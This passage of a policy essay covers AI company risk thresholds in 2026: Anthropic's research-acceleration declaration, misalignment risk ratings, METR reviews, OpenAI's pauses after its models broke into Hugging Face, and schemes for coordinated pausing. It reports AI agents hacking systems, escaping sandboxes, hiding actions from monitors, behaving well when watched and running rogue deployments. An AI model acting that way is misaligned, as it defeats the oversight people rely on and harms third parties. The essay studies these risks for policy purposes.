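| November 10 | The company has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible. Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing the research staff, but Anthropic can also meet the threshold if it expects the pace of progress to double. Counting expectations is useful because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind them is done, so a company that waits for them will act late.

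Even so, the declaration came 118 days after July 15, by which time METR thinks the models might already have crossed the threshold. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made almost eight months' worth of normal progress in those 118 days.

METR may have influenced the decision. It published on November 5, but Anthropic had the right to redact the text beforehand, so the company probably knew the conclusions before it amended its filing on November 2. Legal risk may also have mattered. A company can be sued for misleading investors in such a filing, so it has more reason to correct one promptly than to correct a voluntary safety report.

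### What changed in practice

Outsiders can confirm very little change. Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Under its policy for this threshold, it plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behavior by insiders, including AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and internal tests that find more ways around its filters than all the participants in its public reward program do.

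These are sensible plans for a company whose models do much of its research, but the declaration set no deadline for them. The policy conditionally promises to delay models that cross the threshold, but Anthropic doesn't think its newest released model has crossed it, so it is unclear whether the promises cover any model yet. Anthropic delayed the training of its next model that month but did not tie the delay to the threshold. It had also agreed to give METR closer access in October, before the declaration.

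The biological threshold had a more definite effect in May 2025. Anthropic had specified the ASL-3 safeguards beforehand, so it released Claude Opus 4 with filters in place, though it was not sure that the model had reached the threshold. In November 2026 it was sure enough to declare a crossing, but it had specified much less about what would follow.

The declaration also attracted less notice than it might have. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. METR's assessment, by contrast, made national news the day it appeared, when AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

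### From "very low" to "low"

For its other trigger, Anthropic periodically rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, so there is no single moment when the trigger is crossed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk very low but "not fully negligible" for the models in use in the summer of 2025. The February 2026 rating was also very low. Anthropic kept that rating in a report on Claude Mythos Preview, but judged the risk higher than for earlier models and warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August it raised the rating from very low to low.

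In August, the company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that was both pervasive and unknown to the company. It then argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from any milder misalignment. For pervasive misalignment, it claimed only that safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm.

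To show that unknown pervasive misalignment was unlikely, Anthropic used four kinds of evidence:

- experience with its earlier models
- experiments with training processes designed to produce misaligned models
- an examination of how it had trained the current models
- an assessment of the current models' behavior

The February report had also cited experience with earlier models. This relies on a lack of past incidents, but a misaligned model might behave well while it is too weak to gain by misbehaving. Anthropic acknowledges a related limitation, which is that models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models get larger. Good behavior by smaller models would then be a poor guide to how larger ones behave.

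Four kinds of evidence help less if the same problem can defeat several of them. Suppose Anthropic's models had dangerous hidden aims, and that experience with earlier models and the assessment of current ones would each miss them 30 percent of the time. If the two were independent, both would miss the aims 9 percent of the time. But if there were also a 20 percent chance that the models behave well whenever they suspect people are watching, causing both to fail, the chance of missing the aims would rise to about 27 percent. Experiments that deliberately create misaligned models are valuable partly because researchers know the models are misaligned and can see whether their tests detect it.

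The increase to "low" shows that the rating could still rise after a period without catastrophe. The increase followed several incidents, but it is not clear that they caused it. The August report covered the period to July 15, before Anthropic discovered Claude's break-ins. The concern about Mythos Preview in the report also suggests that more capable models were part of the reason. The link between incidents and ratings is clearer for known chemical and biological weapons, where the filter failure led Anthropic to raise its rating.

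METR's best guess was that the misalignment rating was correct. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

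If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, the rating should hold only while those abilities stay limited. METR estimated two weeks later that they were improving twice as fast as before. A declaration about the pace of research is therefore also a reason to review the misalignment rating early, even if no model has misbehaved.

### Why misalignment triggers are harder to read

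Misuse thresholds are hard to test, but researchers can count how many novices succeed in a laboratory trial. A good result on a misalignment test may show only that the model detected the test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, since its models may detect tests more often than it believes.

AI research ability is hard to measure for a different reason. Once a model solves 98 of 100 tasks, a much better model can solve at most two more, and those two may be faulty. Test designers must then write harder tasks, which take people longer to attempt and check. In the full title of a later post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

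When tests stop being informative, companies survey their staff, but a small survey can't rule out substantial disagreement. If 15 researchers all say that a model could not replace them, up to 18 percent of all researchers could still disagree, at 95 percent confidence. A larger survey would narrow this range but wouldn't make the answers more accurate, since staff may share the same misconceptions about how much AI helps them.

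Staff also have an interest in the result. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails. The AI research threshold is therefore a commercial milestone as well as a warning. Anthropic is trying to bring about the acceleration that this threshold is meant to catch, whereas no company hopes its models will help terrorists. The staff who judge whether the threshold has been crossed may come to see a crossing mainly as a success.

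When AI succeeds in speeding up research, the crossing of a threshold is also harder to notice. Someone may discover a biological attack or a stolen database, but customers see faster research as better products. The evidence that would show them more is commercially sensitive, and Anthropic said it made redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster.

### What keeps a trigger from fading

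Anthropic's record suggests that fixed review deadlines help. Its policy requires a risk report every three to six months, so it had to reconsider its ratings in August whether or not anyone was worried. But a calendar schedule becomes less strict as research accelerates, because six months at double speed produce a year's worth of normal progress. Anthropic could instead require a review after a set amount of progress, or whenever its staff get access to a clearly stronger model.

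An outside reviewer helps too. Without METR, the public would have known only that the August figure was below two, not that one internal indicator was at 1.97. METR also identified the errors in the February survey. It could do this because it saw private records and was free to disagree.

METR was not fully independent, however. Anthropic could redact the November assessment. It could also have vetoed the October review, though it did not redact that review or change its conclusions. METR also has no power to make Anthropic act on a finding. Mowshowitz proposes that Congress obtain the full November assessment, by subpoena if necessary. Government officials could then examine the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

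The most important missing element is a consequence fixed in advance. When a threshold is crossed without visible harm, people who want to continue can argue that nothing has gone wrong, while those who want to act must first agree on what to do. If the company has already chosen the consequence, they only have to settle whether the condition has been met. Choosing it early also lets other companies know what to expect and gives staff time to prepare. The best evidence that this can work is that Anthropic built its biological filters before it needed them.

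### The case against fixed consequences

Severe consequences give a company a reason not to declare a crossing. Anthropic declared this one based on a forecast, when doing so committed it to little. If the rule had required an open-ended halt, the company could have pointed to the 1.4 figure, waited for better data or disputed what counts as a doubling. An honest declaration with mild consequences may be more useful than a strict rule that no company admits has been triggered.

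Because of measurement error, if the best estimate of the pace were exactly two, the true figure might be below the threshold about half the time. A halt would then often be a false alarm that delayed medicine and other benefits. Karnofsky considers such harms when deciding whether a safeguard is worth having. A few false alarms could also make staff and investors less willing to respect the next trigger.

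Anthropic's argument against unilateral pauses applies here too, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a sign that it won't slow down alone. The argument is much stronger against a long halt than against other consequences. For example, keeping better records of what models do inside a company would burden it far less than losing a year, and would protect it whatever its rivals do.

A fixed response can also be wrong because the people who wrote it knew less at the time, as Anthropic concluded about its early rule on models that could copy themselves. And a fixed rule isn't always binding, as when NASA repeatedly waived a launch constraint.

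Graded consequences would address several of these objections. A company might promise extra monitoring when its best estimate of the speed-up reaches 1.5, an outside review within 30 days at 2, and a pause at 3 unless the reviewer accepts its safety argument. A small error in the estimate would change the response by only one step, so the company would have less to gain from disputing the estimate. The reviewer, rather than the company, should decide when a step no longer applies, because by then the company will usually have another period without incident to cite.

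## Attempts at coordination since the crossings

A trigger binds only the company that adopts it, so companies, researchers and governments have looked for ways to act together. Some of these risk little more than embarrassment for a developer, while others would set its work back by months. The less demanding kinds mostly began before July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Developers have taken more demanding steps mostly after incidents, and each has acted alone.

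### Sharing incidents and threat models

The easiest step is for companies to tell one another about attacks, failures and dangerous abilities. In March 2025, two months before the first major crossing, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share such information. The Forum is an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members did not need public alarm to reach this agreement, because a company that warns others about a new attack gives up little and can expect a warning in return.

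Companies are slower to share their own failures, which can bring lawsuits and bad publicity, but alarm seems to have encouraged disclosure. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI began a broad review of what its models had been doing. By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

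The same article shows what can happen when information doesn't reach the people who need it. While testing its defenses, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The flaw would let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Users remained exposed until OpenAI reported the flaw.

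Companies could also pool their records of misuse and their threat models, which describe who might do harm and how. For example, the records of the 50,000 contractors who used Claude without filters could at best be used to show that no more than 6 in 100,000 such people would seek help with a weapon. Five companies with the same record and similar users could together lower that bound to 1.2 in 100,000. Companies could also notice when someone banned by one turned up at another, as may have happened in one of Anthropic's biology cases.

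### Joint outside assessment

A joint assessment is more demanding, because competitors must open their unreleased models to the same outsider. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did this. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI.

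METR studied the risk of a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of AI agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether agents inside the companies had the means to start one, whether they might try, and whether the safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small ones, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to shut them down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

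The break-in that July suggests that METR was right to worry, but the pilot gave it no power to make a company act. Companies could also leave silently at any point before they approved the release of their information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had taken part and left after seeing bad results. Participants could redact their own information, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the exercise's design. Still, no company could veto the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements.

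METR began this work five months before the break-in, so joint assessment does not depend on public alarm. But alarm may lead companies to accept closer inspection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. These "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some embedded evaluators.

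Reviewers with closer access do find problems. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, BNN Bloomberg reports.

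Miranda Bogen of the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside testers can't change a company's behavior without other tools. Those she proposes include common standards of measurement, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

### A common standards body

A standards body could provide common tests, so that companies would no longer each decide what counts as passing. In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body led by the United States and modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. According to Rubio-Licht,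 the essay prompted these talks, which began before that month's public debate about AI safety.

FINRA would be hard to copy. Most brokers who deal with the public must belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. A body that AI companies join voluntarily would lack that power unless a government granted it, and a developer that expected to fail a test could leave.

Elon Musk proposed that the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find faults in a model. They also have reasons to exaggerate those faults and to learn about a competitor's methods, so an independent body would probably still have to settle disputes.

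As of early December, the clearest public result of this interest in standards was an agreement among companies to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. It came with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

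The accord creates no legal duties, sets no common threshold, and imposes no penalty on a company that fails its audit. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord includes a line about keeping models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, which suggests the summer's incidents shaped it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

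### Duties in law

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on the developers of the most capable models. Developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The code requires a company to divide each severe risk, including loss of control over a model, into tiers based mainly on capability. At least one tier must lie above the level its model has reached. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. A company that crosses one threshold therefore always has another ahead and a forecast of when it will reach it, although the company still chooses where that threshold lies.

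Companies that signed the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. The code therefore appears to cover a break-in that injures nobody, which California's law might not cover. It is less clear whether the code covers research models that a developer never meant to release. One such model did most of the hacking in July.

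In California, a large developer must follow the safety framework it has published, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the developer can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore raise a threshold just before its model reached it and still comply with this rule. Outsiders can see the change and the reasons for it, but the law gives them no power to reject it.

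Lawmakers wrote both sets of rules before the incidents of 2026. Congress moved more slowly, and its members proposed stricter rules after those incidents. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes growing efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. In September OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers to embed outside evaluators.

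In November Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development and set a speed limit to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement. The speed limit would come closest to a backup trigger in law, because it would concern how fast AI improves itself rather than what users do with it.

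Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they obeyed every safety rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. One reason is that a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit does too little to deter it from risking a catastrophe.

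### What OpenAI paused

A company can also make a conditional pause, stopping some of its work until it meets a safety condition. OpenAI did this twice in 2026. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the pause OpenAI announced in August as the company's first over safety concerns. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, often while it uses tools and runs code.

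| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July, right after the break-in | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | OpenAI soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the other work case by case |
| Between the break-in and August 18 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Training resumed after OpenAI had strengthened its test environments and monitoring |
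| From August 7 | Work on Astra that did not meet its strictest security rules | Some resumed, but a significant number of tasks were still on hold on August 18 |
| On hold as of August 18 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs continued, to test the model's behavior and the safeguards |
| September | Training of its most capable models | Training resumed on October 1 |

OpenAI paused only part of its work and continued research in other areas and work on products for customers. When it moved paused tasks into more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment research.

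OpenAI also now uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags something. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

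This would cut the time from detection to a pause to about an hour. In June, on-call staff decided that a suspicious test could continue, and two weeks later the models broke into Hugging Face. Under the new rule, staff must show that it is safe to continue, whereas before, someone had to make a case for stopping. This reverses the burden of proof that NASA's managers placed on their engineers before Challenger's launch.

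OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If running the model took up 70 percent of the computing in a training project, monitoring would increase the project's total computing by about 14 percent. A company that takes this on alone is at a disadvantage, so a shared rule would make monitoring easier to keep up.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it, barred internet access, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training. *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks meant to be isolated. These resemble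 the July failures, so the safeguards announced in August had not been enough.

### Threshold or incident

The order of events suggests that the break-in, not a threshold, caused the first stoppage. By July 30, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the break-in forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI did not conclude until a week later that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattack. The September pause also followed an incident.

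The threshold still had effects of its own. Because of the finding about Astra, OpenAI applied its strictest security to all work on the model and extended the new monitoring to all its use with tools. The reason the largest training run stayed on hold is less clear. OpenAI cited the break-in, Astra, and rapid progress in its research. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made the work more urgent.

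The two causes may be connected. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the break-in might have shown "Critical" ability. Astra took no part in it, but people who had just watched other models hack a company may have judged Astra's ambiguous results more cautiously. When OpenAI's models crossed the lower "High" threshold, OpenAI added new safeguards but announced no pause. This is only weak evidence that the incident mattered, because OpenAI's rules never required a pause at "High".

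OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework when it announced the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were theoretical. OpenAI has now applied its strictest rule for the first time, which has taught it something about how to write the rule but also what it gives up by following it.

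### Whether rivals slowed

No other company matched OpenAI's pause that August. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Anthropic may have been right, since companies with different safeguards may need to pause at different times, but OpenAI was left with the disadvantages of pausing alone. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before.

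Staff at several AI companies had already explained why they expected this in a statement published on July 28, "Pacing the Frontier". *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signers from that day, shows 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. About three quarters worked at Anthropic or OpenAI. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down if that became necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down. They wrote that intense competition kept any one company from acting alone, and Axios compared this situation to the prisoner's dilemma. In Barrett's model of such games, the dilemma disappears if everyone fears a large enough loss at a threshold they all recognize. The companies had no shared threshold, and Anthropic and OpenAI had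 just reached different conclusions about whether to pause.

Amodei went further in September and called for an actual slowdown, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the models that attacked Hugging Face had pursued their goal as a group with what he saw as dangerous devotion. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned group could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

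Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked AI progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

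According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Altman and Musk both responded favorably. Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Karpf agrees that competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Equal limits on everyone would tend to preserve the leader's position, which is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set them, though not a reason to reject them.

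By December the support had produced few shared commitments. Anthropic had unilaterally delayed one training run by at least six weeks. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* endorsed pacing through "collective action among frontier labs" and government measures, but left its concrete proposals for later. Mowshowitz objects that by racing to build superintelligence while trying to lead on safeguards, Anthropic pushes its rivals to do both. He thinks the gain in safeguards doesn't make up for the racing, because he considers even Anthropic's safeguards badly inadequate.

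### The coordinated pausing proposal

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had worked out a way to stop together three years earlier, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The developer or an auditor notifies the other developers, who pause related work.
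4. Researchers analyze the danger and develop suitable precautions.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets an agreed safety threshold.

"Coordinated Pausing" describes four versions of its scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or they could agree with one another to pause. They could also hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any of their models failed its tests. In the most demanding version, the law would require developers to test their models and to pause.

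The events of August 2026 were close to a trial of voluntary coordination. OpenAI tested Astra, restricted its work on the model and announced this publicly. Its rivals knew within a day but did not pause. OpenAI had also not published an agreed standard for resuming work, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had waited long enough.

Public pressure may not be enough to make this version work, and some companies can face more of it than others. On November 18, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also criticized the company for dropping its pledge to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. Such criticism gives companies a reason to keep their promises. But if it falls mainly on a company that made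 promises and disclosed its failures, other companies may decide not to make promises or disclose failures.

A signed agreement would raise antitrust problems. US law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar rule. An agreement to delay new models could look like an agreement to limit supply. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Alaga and Schuett consider antitrust law a central obstacle, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination will need government support for legal reasons.

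A single auditor could reduce direct contact between rivals, though a court might still treat matching contracts as one agreement. A law requiring the pause, or an antitrust exemption for narrow safety agreements, would be a firmer solution. Information about dangers is easier to share lawfully than plans for releases or prices, which is another reason information sharing came first.

Verification is the other main problem. If the leading company is three months ahead, a rival that secretly trains through a two-week pause closes about 15 percent of the gap. Each company must therefore trust that the others have stopped. An evaluator inside each one could check which training runs were active and whether staff had moved any elsewhere. The companies would also have to define "related" work. OpenAI's August pause left smaller runs going, and a rival could call a large run small or describe capability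 research as safety research.

False alarms would also become more common, because one failed test would stop everyone. Suppose five companies each test four models a year, and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding a danger. A company acting alone would face at least one false alarm in about 19 percent of years, compared with 64 percent under a joint scheme. Requiring a second, independent test with the same error rate would cut the joint figure to about 5 percent, but only if the two tests didn't share a flaw. Any real danger could also grow while everyone waited for the second result. A short, narrow pause after the first failure and a wider one after the second would be a reasonable compromise.

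### Agreements between states

An agreement between governments could bind companies that would never join a voluntary scheme. One obstacle is the belief, common in Washington, that an American slowdown would give China the lead. Nolan reports that some experts want something like nuclear arms control, with mutual limits and inspections. Amodei supports talks with China but wants to keep export controls on advanced chips in the meantime.

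In September 2026 the White House took a much smaller first step by announcing a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Sharing information is the least demanding kind of coordination, and these are the two governments that would find a joint pause hardest to arrange. A hotline lets one government tell the other that an attack came from an escaped model and not from its military, but it doesn't show either government how fast the other is developing AI.

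The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests that summer. They did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, by which time they could count each other's silos by satellite. Governments have no equally simple way to monitor AI training, though large data centers are easier to find than the programs running inside them.

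### Whether action needs a harmful event

Many people who work on AI policy expect governments and companies to act only after a "warning shot", an event harmful enough to alarm everyone but not so harmful that it is too late to respond. Past disasters give this view some support. A bill to strengthen American drug law had been stalled in Congress for about four years when, in 1937, a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress passed the bill the next year.

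OpenAI's behavior supports it too. Both of its pauses followed incidents, and Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Amodei cited the same event when he called for a slowdown. Neither man had stopped training in response to the biological crossings of 2025 or years of written warnings.

But a good deal happened without any harmful event. The European and Californian rules, the agreement to share information and METR's joint assessment all came before the break-in. On June 4, 2026, more than a month before it, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The US government also intervened before then. According to Axios, it took on an unprecedented role as gatekeeper after Anthropic revealed in April that Claude Mythos could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. Export controls later forced the company to suspend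 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks.

That suspension was compulsory and imposed a serious burden, and it followed a demonstration of ability, not a disaster. So a serious burden can be accepted before people have been hurt. Developers, though, seem so far to have paused training voluntarily only after something that directly concerned them went wrong, or when they judged that they could tolerate a short delay. Even the break-in hurt no one, and Amodei himself says it did minimal economic damage, so an event can change minds without being a tragedy.

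Waiting for such an event carries the risk that the first one is a catastrophe. If small incidents are ten times as common as catastrophes, and both occur at random, that chance is about 9 percent. Misaligned models might avoid small failures that would expose them. If that made small incidents and catastrophes equally common, the chance would rise to 50 percent.

A warning shot also doesn't determine the response. After the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened its monitoring, members of Congress proposed new duties, and the president asked companies to police themselves. The drug law of 1938 passed quickly after the poisonings partly because its supporters had already spent years writing and revising it. Companies and lawmakers who expect to need an incident before they can act could use the time beforehand to agree on the tests, the auditor, the antitrust exemption and the conditions for resuming.
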